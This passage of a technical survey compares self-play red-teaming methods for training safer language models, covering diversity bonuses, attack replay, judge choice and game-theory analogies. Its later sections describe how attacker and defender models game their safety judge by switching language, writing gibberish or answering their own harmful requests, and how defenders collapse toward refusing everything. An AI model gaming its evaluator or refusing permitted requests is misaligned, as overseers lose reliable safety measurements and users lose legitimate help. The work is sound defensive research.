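Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3 percent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. The effective number of tactics, which discounts rarely used ones, was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. If this number is the exponential of the entropy, as is common, the normalised entropies are about 0.18 and 0.43. Self-play reduced the narrowing considerably, but the attacker still relied on a small part of the list.

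The attacker trained against a fixed defender kept producing attacks about the same few subjects, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else. Training the defender too did not guarantee variety, since self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all the versions Liu and colleagues compared.

AdvGRPO's attacker also narrowed its range of attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that measures to keep its token choices random did not fix this. An attacker can vary its wording without varying its strategy. If it chooses between two synonyms at each of 20 places in a prompt, it can write over a million different prompts that all use the same role-play.

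MAGIC (Yu et al.) used 600 harmful requests to test attackers from several stages of training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The four outside defenders, which were not co-trained with the attacker, are Gemini 2.5 Flash and ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Attacker | Average of four outside defenders | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
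|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.46 | 10.50 | 10.33 |
| MAGIC, no warm-up | 47.33 | 9.00 | 6.83 |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88 | 7.67 | 4.00 |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| DACE, no warm-up | 52.67 | 15.50 | 4.33 |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46 | 15.00 | 4.50 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71 | 16.33 | 5.33 |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker lost two thirds of its success against outside defenders and became weaker than a model with no attack training. DACE's attacker kept improving. (The papers disagree about one row. The figures that Yu and colleagues give for MAGIC without a warm-up match those that Wen and colleagues report for an attacker that had one.)

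Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to strategy collapse, but their measurements support this only in part. In the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacks covered 46 percent of the grid and DACE's covered 88 percent. But by normalised entropy, the measure in the definition, the two attackers were almost equally varied (0.71 for MAGIC and 0.72 for DACE), because DACE's attacker used many of its extra cells only rarely.

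A shortage of successes may also have contributed. If all prompts were equally hard, a success rate of 3.8 percent would mean that about 86 percent of the attacker's groups of four rewrites contained no successes and so gave it nothing to learn from, however varied the rewrites were.

### Paying the attacker for unused strategies

DACE asks the attacker to name a cell of the grid before it writes each prompt. An archive stores successful attacks and counts how many fall in each cell. A new attack earns a bonus according to how much it would raise the archive's entropy, divided by the largest rise that any single attack could produce:

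$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{\text{with }x})-H(p)}{\max_b\big[H(p_{\text{with }b})-H(p)\big]}\right)$$

In an invented example, an archive with a four-cell grid holds ten attacks: seven role-play, two technical, one in slang and none with a historical setting. Its entropy is 0.802.

| Style of the new attack | Entropy afterwards | Change | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical setting | 1.034 | +0.232 | 1.00 |
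| Slang | 0.908 | +0.106 | 0.46 |
| Technical | 0.860 | +0.058 | 0.25 |
| Role-play | 0.760 | −0.042 | 0 |

The division keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive grows. In an archive of 4,000 attacks, even an attack in an empty cell would raise the entropy by only about 0.001, too little to affect training. After the division, that attack still gets a bonus of 1.

An attack that fails gets half the bonus, so the attacker has something to learn from even when every rewrite in a group fails. If one of four failed rewrites gets a bonus of 0.5 and the others get nothing, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, as large as if it alone had succeeded. But the archive stores only successes, so a cell where attacks never work stays empty, and failed attacks there keep getting the half bonus.

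The attacker could also name a rare cell and then write an ordinary attack. Yu and colleagues used a separate classifier to check 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training, and it agreed with the attacker's label at least 94 percent of the time. The prompts on which they disagreed earned no larger a bonus than the rest, which suggests that these prompts were ambiguous rather than deliberately mislabelled.

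Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare text instead of strategies. Their system trains an attacker, a defender and the judge in turns. The attacker pays a penalty when its prompt resembles earlier successful attacks, either in its word sequences or in its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a similarity $z$ between 0 and 1, each part of the penalty is a weight multiplied by

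$$e^{kz}-1,\qquad k=\log(11/6).$$

This equals 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1, so close copies cost disproportionately more.

Tan and colleagues removed the penalty and the co-training separately. Their diversity score combines the same two kinds of similarity, and a higher score means more variety. Attack success is in percent.

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
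|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Co-training did far more for attack diversity than the penalty did. The attackers with the least varied attacks beat the weaker target most often and the stronger one least often, so a high success rate against one weak target can hide a loss of diversity.

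An attacker can avoid this measure's penalty by rewording the same trick. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar text measure to argue that self-play alone makes strategies diverse. Its system, SSP (Safety Self-Play), scored as high as an attacker trained with an explicit diversity reward, but the score measures only how much the wording varied.

### Replaying old attacks

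To reduce forgetting, DACE retests the defender on stored attacks. Each defender batch contains 64 fresh attacks and 32 old ones. Testing every stored attack at every step would take too much compute, so the system estimates which ones are still dangerous.

It keeps two numbers for each attack, $s$ for tests in which the attack succeeded and $f$ for tests in which it failed. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, turns them into an estimate of the threat:

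$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters with $s=1$ and $f=0$, because it has just worked, so its estimate is 0.67. One update then goes as follows.

1. At the start of the next round, the system multiplies both numbers by 0.9, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. The attack now has $s=0.9$, and its estimate is 0.66.
2. The system draws a random value from every attack's Beta distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This is Thompson sampling. It favours dangerous attacks but also picks uncertain ones, whose draws vary more.
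3. The defender answers each replayed attack four times. If any answer is unsafe, $s$ rises by 1. If all four are safe, $f$ rises by 1.
4. If our attack failed, it now has $s=0.9$ and $f=1$, and its estimate is 0.49. If it succeeded, it has $s=1.9$ and $f=0$, and its estimate is 0.74.

The system deletes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two numbers add up to more than 2. Our attack would survive one failure, but a second failure in the same round would lower its estimate to 0.39, and the system would delete it.

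The average estimate in the archive stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that replay keeps finding attacks that still work. This is weak evidence, because the estimate for an attack that the system never tested again would fall only from 0.67 to 0.57 over the run's ten rounds. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps also allow only 4,800 replays, and the archive can hold 4,000 attacks, so the system can test most of a full archive only once or twice.

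SSP chooses what to replay with a simpler formula. It stores prompts that the defender handled badly, as well as requests for which the attacker failed to write a good attack, and gives each item a priority of

$$(1-\bar r)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the reward the model earned on the item last time, from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely replayed items. With 1,000 items and $c=0.5$, an item with a reward of 0.25 and no replays scores 2.06, while one with a reward of 0 and five replays scores 1.54. The system therefore picks the item it has not yet replayed, even though the model did worse on the other one.

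After a replay, the new reward overwrites the old one, and the item leaves the pool if the reward is high enough. One lucky answer can therefore remove a dangerous attack. If an attack works 60 percent of the time, a single test would have a 40 percent chance of discarding it. DACE would need two tests in a row with four safe answers each, which would happen less than once in a thousand times.

Replay helped SSP. Averaged over six attack methods, attacks succeeded against its Qwen2.5-7B defender 5.1 percent of the time without replay, 4.2 percent with replay but without the priority formula, and 2.0 percent with both. The corresponding averages for the Mistral model were 6.5, 5.6 and 5.3 percent, so the formula added little there. Wang and colleagues measured only final robustness, not how often old attacks succeeded over time, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from less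 forgetting.

### Separating the two remedies

The DACE paper tests the remedies separately on Qwen2.5-7B in its appendices. For each run, Yu and colleagues measured forgetting by replaying 4,000 attacks stored around step 100 against the final defender. All figures are percentages.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest benign compliance | Grid covered at step 300 | Success of step-100 attacks at the end |
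|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 94.5 | – | – |
| MAGIC with the grid | 19.3 | 92.8 | – | – |
| Replay, no grid or bonus | 17.8 | 92.0 | – | – |
| Replay and grid, no bonus | 15.0 | 92.4 | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Grid and bonus, no replay | 16.0 | 90.0 | 99.1 | 24.5 |
| Full DACE | 6.8 | 94.0 | 100 | 7.3 |
| Full DACE, no attacker warm-up | 30.1 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 9.7 |

Without the bonus, successful attacks stayed in about a third of the grid, with the same entropy as an even spread over 12 cells. Old attacks remained mostly ineffective. Without replay, attacks spread over almost the whole grid, but a quarter of those from step 100 still worked at the end, compared with 12.8 percent of those from step 300, as one would expect if the defender was forgetting. In the full system, the two rates were nearly equal, at 7.3 and 8.1 percent.

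Each remedy therefore acts mainly on its own problem, but also has some effect on the other. Without replay, attacks covered 75 percent of the grid at step 100, compared with 89 percent in the full system. Without the bonus, 11.7 percent of the step-300 attacks worked at the end, compared with 8.1 percent in the full system. This fits the idea that collapse and forgetting make each other worse, but the effects are small and each version was run only once.

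The replay test also favours replay because the full system's defender had trained on some of the test prompts. Part of its advantage may therefore come from memorising those prompts. Each run was also tested on its own old attacks, which may have differed in difficulty between runs.

Across three full runs, the standard deviation of attack success on WildJailbreak was 0.7 percentage points for DACE and 1.6 for MAGIC. The 2-point gain from replay alone could therefore be chance, but the 8-point gain from adding the bonus to replay and the grid is too large to be chance. The grid alone added only half a point, which suggests that a list of strategies helps little unless the attacker is rewarded for using it.

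The last row of the table shows that good results on the two diagnostics don't guarantee a strong defender, because a varied attacker can still be too weak to teach the defender much. Without a warm-up, the attacker eventually covered 95 percent of the grid and the defender kept most of its resistance to old attacks, but the defender did worse on WildJailbreak than all the other versions.

### Where DACE's defender still fails

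Yu and colleagues also ran cross-play on HarmBench between attackers and defenders from different rounds. Attackers succeeded 1.56 to 3.44 percent of the time against defenders from their own round, and attackers from earlier rounds never exceeded 1.88 percent against later defenders. This is better evidence of retention than the replay test because old attackers write their prompts for a separate set of requests. But the counts are small. If the test used HarmBench's 320 plain requests, as the percentages suggest, attackers succeeded 5 to 11 times against defenders from their own round, and earlier attackers succeeded at most 6 times against later defenders.

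In the table of attackers and defenders above, the untrained model beats DACE's defender 10.33 percent of the time, about twice as often as DACE's own final attacker does. The untrained model beats MAGIC's defender 10.50 percent of the time, so DACE's more varied training brought no measurable advantage against an opponent that neither defender had trained with.

The choice of judge also affects the results. The model that scored WildJailbreak in the ablations had also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o scored WildJailbreak instead, the large gap nearly vanished, with attacks succeeding 25.7 percent of the time against DACE and 26.2 percent against MAGIC. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, DACE kept a lead under GPT-4o, with attacks succeeding 12.1 percent of the time compared with 17.1 percent for MAGIC.

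DACE also did better against the search methods that were hard for MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender to resist. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 54.7 to 42.8 percent and PAIR's from 25.3 to 17.8 percent, while TAP's hardly changed, going from 35.6 to 33.4 percent.

Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remain the biggest weakness. X-Teaming, an automated method for such attacks, tried ten strategies on each of 158 harmful requests. At least one strategy worked for 79.1 percent of the requests against DACE's defender, compared with 85.4 percent for MAGIC and 94.9 percent for the original model. All of DACE's training attacks are single prompts, so neither the grid nor the archive covers multi-turn attacks.

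The variety of DACE's attacker did transfer to newer models. Yu and colleagues tested three attackers inside the AutoDAN-Turbo search. DACE's attacker succeeded on 15.0 percent of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9 percent against GPT-5.5, compared with 12.2 and 12.8 percent for MAGIC's attacker and 6.9 and 10.0 percent for an untrained model. Without the search, a single attempt by DACE's attacker worked less than 4 percent of the time, so it seems to have learned a useful range of starting points rather than one reliable trick.

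### Populations of opponents in games

Fictitious play, a method from game theory that George Brown proposed in 1951, keeps players from chasing only the latest opponent. Each player responds to an average of the opponent's past strategies. Old strategies keep some weight in that average, so a player who becomes vulnerable to one of them does worse.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They first showed that agents that learn together adapt closely to their partners. On one small laser-tag map, agents lost about a third of their reward when paired with partners from a different training run with the same settings.

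PSRO (policy-space response oracles) keeps every policy it has trained. It plays them all against one another, uses the table of results to find the mixture of policies each side should play, and trains a new policy for each side as a best response to the opponent's mixture. It then adds the new policies to the table and repeats.

In the invented cross-play tables given earlier, PSRO would train against old opponents only when they still matter. In the table where the two sides chase each other in a circle, the attacker's best mixture uses all three checkpoints equally, so a new defender would train against all three. In the table where both sides improve, the latest attacker is the best against every defender, so PSRO would train only against that attacker, just as ordinary co-training does.

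*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, which used a league with several kinds of player. Its main agents played 35 percent of their games against themselves and 50 percent against past players from the league, favouring those they often lost to. They played most of the remaining 15 percent against past versions of themselves that they could no longer beat and against old exploiters, which are agents trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses.

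The preference for difficult opponents can be strong. If an opponent's weight is the square of the main agent's chance of losing to it, an opponent that wins 70 percent of the time gets 49 times the weight of one that wins 10 percent. Exploiters didn't have to play well in general, and the league periodically reset them to a network trained on human games so that they would look for new weaknesses.

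AlphaStar reached a level above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. When the researchers compared training methods, plain self-play produced nearly as high a rating as self-play mixed with games against past opponents, but it led to more forgetting, which the rating alone would not have revealed.

### Adversaries in control and Go

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained controllers for simulated robots against an adversary that also learned. The adversary learned to push the robot off balance and the controller learned to keep it moving, with the two trained in turns. These controllers coped better than ordinary ones with changes in mass and friction, even though the adversary had only applied forces.

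Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues found this result less dependable in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). Training against a single adversary did not consistently produce robust controllers, and new adversaries could easily exploit the ones it did produce. The researchers then started several adversaries from different random weights and picked one at random for each stretch of training. The resulting controllers were more robust and harder to exploit than those trained against one adversary, and about as robust as those trained on randomly varied physics.

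Go is a harder test because its best programs have played millions of games against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games, even though human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe.

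In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made positions, training in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and using a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the same ring, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples of it but not the ring in general.

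### What carries over to language models

Developers can keep old opponents in training more easily with language models than in StarCraft, at least for single-turn attacks, because they can store an old attacker's prompts instead of running it again.

Keeping a few old attackers would still have helped MAGIC. Its attacker was three times as successful against outside defenders at step 150 as at step 300, and a league would have kept the step-150 version in training after the current one declined. Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit from using multiple defenders. An attacker trained against several defenders beat all three test models more often than one trained against a single defender.

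Replay and old checkpoints can only bring back attacks that the run has already found. To find new ones, the developer could adapt the idea of exploiters by starting a new attacker from the warmed-up model every few rounds, training it against the current defender, and adding its successful prompts to the archive. AlphaStar's dependence on human games and DACE's ablation both suggest keeping the warm-up.

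Other parts of the evidence transfer less well to language models. StarCraft and Go have definite winners, but the judge that scores a language model can be wrong, and a population of attackers may all exploit the same error. Pinto and colleagues' adversary controlled only a few forces, so a small number of random starts could cover much of its possible behaviour. Prompts vary in far more ways, and several attackers that start from the same language model may all find the same trick. DACE avoids this by listing strategies in advance, but that works only for the strategies listed.

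Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so it should be easier to defend than a chatbot, and the failure of defences there is a reason for caution. Adversarial training may still help language models, because a developer can also add filters and limit how often someone may try an attack, whereas Go researchers could train their adversary for millions of steps against a frozen program.

The Go experiments suggest a stricter final test, which is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. Yu and colleagues tested DACE's defender with search methods and with attackers from their own runs, but not with an attacker trained from scratch against the final model. Their whole co-training run fits on one machine with eight GPUs, so the test would be practical.

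## How attacker and defender exploit the judge

A new attacker trained against the finished defender would still need a judge to decide which attacks had worked. During training, the attacker and defender both learn to do whatever the judge rewards, even when its labels are wrong. This is reward hacking in the narrower sense, and co-training makes it easier.

### Why two learners strain a judge more than one

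Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples. For example, a judge might label 99 percent of exchanges correctly, with all its errors on 2 percent of prompts, where it is wrong half the time. A defender that trains on a fixed sample of prompts would rarely see these, so it could gain little from the errors. But if such prompts earn an attacker more reward, it might raise their share to 40 percent. The judge, with the same weights, would then mislabel 20 percent of the training exchanges, and the defender would have many chances to learn which answers the judge mislabels.

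In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains when the judge labels a harmless answer harmful, and the defender gains when the judge labels a harmful answer harmless. The attacker therefore moves toward prompts that cause false alarms, and training on these prompts makes the defender avoid harmless answers. If a jailbreak works but the judge misses it, the attacker loses points and the defender earns them for the harmful answer. The attacker then stops using the jailbreak in training, although the defender is still vulnerable to it.

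A disguised harmful request can cause two errors in Self-RedTeam's scoring, because WildGuard labels both the attacker's prompt and the defender's answer. Suppose each part of the reward is worth one point and WildGuard labels a disguised harmful request benign. A defender that refuses gains a point for a harmless answer but loses one for refusing an apparently benign request. A defender that complies gains both points if WildGuard also labels its harmful answer harmless, so the training update makes that answer more likely.

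AdvGame and MAGIC avoid part of the problem by using the seed's known class instead of a new label for the rewrite. AdvGame's judge also compares the defender's answers with the original seed and is never given the attacker's wording.

Replay can preserve the judge's mistakes. DACE deletes a new attack only after more than one safe verdict, which Yu and colleagues present as protection against a single wrong label. But if the judge repeatedly mistakes harmless answers to a prompt for harmful ones, that prompt's threat estimate stays high and DACE keeps replaying it.

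### The attacker's shortcuts

The attacker can win more easily by changing the request than by disguising it. Self-RedTeam discourages this by rewarding rewrites that stay in their seed's class and penalizing those that don't. Suppose again that each part of the reward is worth one point, and that the seed is benign. If the attacker rewrites it faithfully and the defender answers properly, the attacker loses two points on the exchange and gains one for keeping the class, for a total of −1. If the attacker ignores the seed and writes a harmful request that reliably works, it gains two points and loses one, for a total of +1, so the penalty is too small to make the faithful rewrite score higher.

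When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high but the faithfulness of its rewrites fell to about 60 percent. If this figure measures the same class match as the reward, it is close to the worst case, since an attacker that wrote only harmful prompts would score 50 percent because half of the seeds are benign. A class match is also a loose test, because a request about weapons can become a request for disinformation and still pass, as both are harmful.

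In AdvGame, an unfaithful rewrite can never beat a faithful one, so faithfulness works as a veto instead of a penalty. The attacker's instructions define faithfulness differently for harmful and benign seeds. For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed, so the attacker can't water the request down. For a benign seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, so the attacker can't add something harmful.

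TriPlay-RL's check is closer to Self-RedTeam's. A language model decides whether the rewrite keeps the seed's meaning and goal, and the attacker gets a bonus if it does. An attack that fails this check could still receive more reward than the bonus if it works well enough.

A faithfulness check also gives the attacker another judge to exploit. AdvGame uses the same language model, with different instructions, for all its judging, so a weakness in that model could affect both the faithfulness check and the comparison of answers.

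The attacker can also try to make the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame's rubric for harmful requests rates answers from 0 to 10 by how well they deflect. Direct answers and unreadable text both get 0 to 2 points. The table shows what would happen if the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's score, and what happens when the attacker instead earns points for compliance. The numbers are invented but follow the rubric.

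| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's score for deflection | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gibberish earns the attacker as much as a real jailbreak under negated rewards, but nothing under swapped rewards. On benign seeds, the defender earns points for compliance and the attacker for deflection, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing there either. AdvGame compares answers instead of adding up points, but the ranking is the same. Paulus and colleagues argue for this design but don't report an ablation that restores only the negated rewards, so the design's effect on the defender is unmeasured.

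AdvGRPO uses its rubric to guard against gibberish. GPT-4.1 scores an answer on several criteria and the system multiplies the scores, so an off-topic answer earns the attacker almost nothing, however harmful it is.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another failure that is common, especially in multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker itself answers the harmful request. This may increase the attacker's reward because the defender's reply then repeats or builds on what the attacker wrote. AdvGRPO sets the attacker's prompt-quality score to zero when the prompt contains code blocks, headers or numbered lists, which are typical of an answer. This crude rule would miss an answer in plain paragraphs, and it doesn't change the separate reward for eliciting harm.

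### The defender's shortcuts

The defender can exploit the judge only through its own answers. One way is to switch language, which presumably works because the judge reads some languages less reliably. AdvGRPO sets the defender's reward to zero when the request is in English and more than 30 percent of the letters in the answer are non-Latin. This rule catches answers in Russian or Chinese but would not catch Indonesian, which is written in the Latin alphabet.

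The defender can also earn reward by writing nonsense. On harmful requests, AdvGRPO's defender earns one minus the attacker's score, so an off-topic reply gets nearly the full reward. Benign requests have a separate helpfulness score, which limits this exploit to prompts that the defender recognises as attacks. In Self-RedTeam, a nonsensical reply to a benign request earns both points, because the labels count it as neither harmful nor a refusal.

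Some evidence suggests that Self-RedTeam's reward neglects quality. On AlpacaEval 2, self-play alone cut the 14-billion-parameter defender's win rate from 36.9 to 21.0 percent, and adding supervised training on ordinary conversations raised it to 38.1 percent. But the win rate was 37.7 percent after self-play without private reasoning, so the labels can't be the only cause of the drop.

A defender may also settle on borderline answers. DACE counts Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmful, so the defender loses points for such answers. Refusal is a more general way to get a good score from a safety judge, and no rule about wording or language can block it.

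The models learn to get around each of these rules. Yu and colleagues therefore kept one check out of the reward, the classifier that audited whether DACE's attacker labelled its strategies accurately. They argue that if they had rewarded agreement with the classifier, the attacker would have learned its blind spots.

### Scoring answers in pairs or one at a time

AdvGame normally shows its judge both of the defender's answers together. In an ablation, Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won. The table shows attack success rates in percent against the Qwen defender and the defender's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness where higher is better.

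| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Answers scored separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Answers scored in pairs | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |

Scoring answers separately reduced attack success only 60 to 65 percent as much as comparing them in pairs. It also did worse on all three safety tests than the earlier run in which the judge compared pairs but the attacker learned only the output format. In AdvGame, how the judge scored answers mattered more than whether the attacker improved.

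In the training curves, scoring answers separately looked better because both models got higher validation rewards. Paulus and colleagues call this misleading, because each run's rewards came from its own judging method. They think separate scores are easier to exploit, though they don't claim this always holds.

Noise could explain part of the result without any exploitation. Under AdvGame's sample instructions, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 even when it sees both, so the benefit must come from seeing them side by side. Suppose one answer is truly a point better and each separate score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The judge then scores the better answer higher 64 percent of the time. If seeing both answers cuts the standard deviation of each error to half a point, that rises to 92 percent.

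A developer could tell the two explanations apart by having one outside judge score saved defenders from both runs. Noise alone would slow the defender's improvement. With exploitation, the training reward would keep rising while the outside judge's score stalled or fell.

In AdvGame's GRPO version, pairwise judging improved safety but noticeably reduced general ability, so Paulus and colleagues used separate scores for their main GRPO results. Their comparison of GRPO with online DPO therefore changes both the judging and the update rule. When both methods use separate scores, online DPO does better on DAN, GRPO does better on WildJailbreak, and they are nearly equal on HarmBench.

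Paulus and colleagues also replaced the usual 32-billion-parameter judge with one of 7 billion parameters, the same size as the defender. Rewards rose, which they saw as a possible sign of reward hacking. The concern is reasonable, but the smaller judge may give higher scores for the same behavior. Scoring the exchanges from both runs with the larger judge would show whether the defender had improved.

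### Testing with other judges

Liu and colleagues give three reasons why Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of WildGuard. First, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. This model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures and better than the original model on 10. If the earlier gains had come from fitting WildGuard's quirks, training with a different judge should have made the model's WildGuard scores worse.

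Their second reason is that search attacks also succeeded less often when other judges scored them. According to HarmBench's classifier, PAIR's success rate against the same model fell from 30.5 to 18.5 percent.

The third reason is weaker. Liu and colleagues point to four tests, including DAN and XSTest, that come with their own labels. These labels can establish that a prompt is harmful, but a judge still has to assess the answer. Wen and colleagues scored MAGIC's defender on DAN with three different judges and got attack success rates of 4.3, 12.7 and 8.3 percent.

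Wen and colleagues also scored Self-RedTeam with all three judges, which is a better test because they did not develop Self-RedTeam. The table shows attack success rates in percent on WildJailbreak for defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues added the figures for DACE. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward for MAGIC and DACE.

| Defender | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
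| Original model | 70.1 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 56.8 | 40.1 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| DACE | 6.8 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

Self-RedTeam reduces attack success by 34 to 39 percent of its original value under all three judges. Paulus and colleagues found a reduction of 41 percent using GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues found 43 percent using WildGuard. These results are good evidence that the defender is safer on WildJailbreak. The gain on DAN is less certain, because Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell from 39.0 to 22.2 percent, while Paulus and colleagues found 36.3 percent both before and after training. Differences in the saved models or test settings may contribute, since Wen and colleagues, using WildGuard, also found a smaller fall than Liu and colleagues.

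The choice of judge affects the size of DACE's result more than the ranking. Yu and colleagues accept that the near-zero rates do not persist under other judges, and they attribute those rates to scoring a defender with the judge it trained against. The table partly supports this explanation, since Qwen3Guard finds more failures than GPT-4o in the original model but fewer in the two defenders it helped train.

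They also trained a version of DACE with WildGuard as the judge and scored it with Qwen3Guard. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 7.4 percent of the time, almost as rarely as against the version trained with Qwen3Guard. The low rate therefore can't come only from fitting Qwen3Guard. The two classifiers may miss the same harmful answers, or both may accept borderline answers that GPT-4o counts as harmful.

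HarmBench's 320 plain requests show a similar pattern. Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o give nearly the same rate for the original model, 25.0 and 25.6 percent, but 0.9 and 12.2 percent after DACE's training. Yu and colleagues note a gap of similar size for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, so it is not specific to their method. The same judge model can also give different results under different evaluation protocols. Under a second protocol that also uses GPT-4o, the rate falls from 40.5 percent before training to 6.2 percent after.

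DACE beats MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons of attack success under WildGuard and GPT-4o, although some of the margins are tiny. (The Qwen comparisons are the safer guide. For Llama, the published figures for the original model and MAGIC are almost identical under Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which would be surprising for two different judges.)

AdvGame and AdvGRPO are less exposed to this problem because their main safety results come from judges that supplied no training reward. But none of these tests rules out an error that every judge shares, since language models trained to recognise similar signs of harm may all miss the same harmful answer. To check for such errors, people would have to read a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. If they found no harmful answers among 300, the true share of harmful answers in that group would probably be below 1 percent.

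### Judges that learn too

Tan and colleagues argue that a fixed judge can't remain reliable as the other models change, so TriPlay-RL alternates between training the attacker, the defender and the judge, which it calls the evaluator. The evaluator sorts the defender's answers into harmful ones (−1 point), simple refusals (0), and safe answers that offer useful guidance (1).

The evaluator learns from exchanges that the attacker and defender have just produced. Several outside models vote on whether each answer is safe, others vote on whether it is useful, and the result is treated as the correct label. Because neither the attacker nor the defender sets these labels, the evaluator is not a third opponent in the usual sense. It can learn about new kinds of attack this way, but it also learns any mistake that most of the voting models share.

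Tan and colleagues measured the evaluator's accuracy on 3,000 labelled examples before and after training. It rose from 48.2 to 56.2 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 54.9 to 64.3 percent for the 8-billion model, and from 97.0 to 98.2 percent for the 14-billion model. If errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, the smallest evaluator rewards useful answers more than harmful ones by an average of 0.45 points before training and 0.69 after. A perfect evaluator would have a gap of 2 points. The largest evaluator's gap is already 1.91 before training, so it has little room to improve.

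The defender became safer at all three sizes, which suggests that even a very inaccurate judge can be useful if its errors are not easy to exploit. But the accuracy test does not measure how well the evaluator judges answers from its own training run. The test uses answers from an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, and Tan and colleagues kept only those on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that an attacker would target.

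A learning judge also makes the defender's score harder to interpret. If $R_t$ is the judge's scoring rule at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the exchanges at that step, the change in the logged score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[R_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]=\text{gain}+\text{shift}+\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[R_{t+1}-R_t].$$

The gain and shift are the same as before, measured with the old judge. The last term is the change due to the judge alone. A defender's score could rise because the defender improved, the attacker weakened, or the judge became more lenient.

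Tan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluator errors may grow over successive rounds and that training could become unstable if one of the three models improves much faster than the others. Their ablations don't settle whether training the evaluator helps, because none of them freezes it while the attacker and defender continue to learn. A further experiment could compare a run with a frozen evaluator to the full system, using the same outside judge for both. Developers could also have every saved version of the evaluator score the same exchanges, some of them labelled by people, to see whether its standards had drifted and whether it had become more accurate.

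## Collapse toward refusing everything

Even with a judge that labels every answer correctly, a defender can end up refusing almost every prompt, because a refusal is never harmful. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium is safe on every prompt. This doesn't rule out refusing everything, since a defender that does so is also safe on every prompt, and the proof itself uses refusal as a fallback.

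### What the safety theorems guarantee

In the idealised game, a harmful answer scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also assume that a plain refusal always scores zero, whatever the prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful. Let $V(\rho,\pi)$ be the defender's average score, which the attacker tries to lower. Suppose that $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, but that the defender answers some prompt $x_0$ harmfully. Let $\rho_0$ be an attacker that sends only $x_0$, and $\pi_0$ a defender that refuses everything. Then

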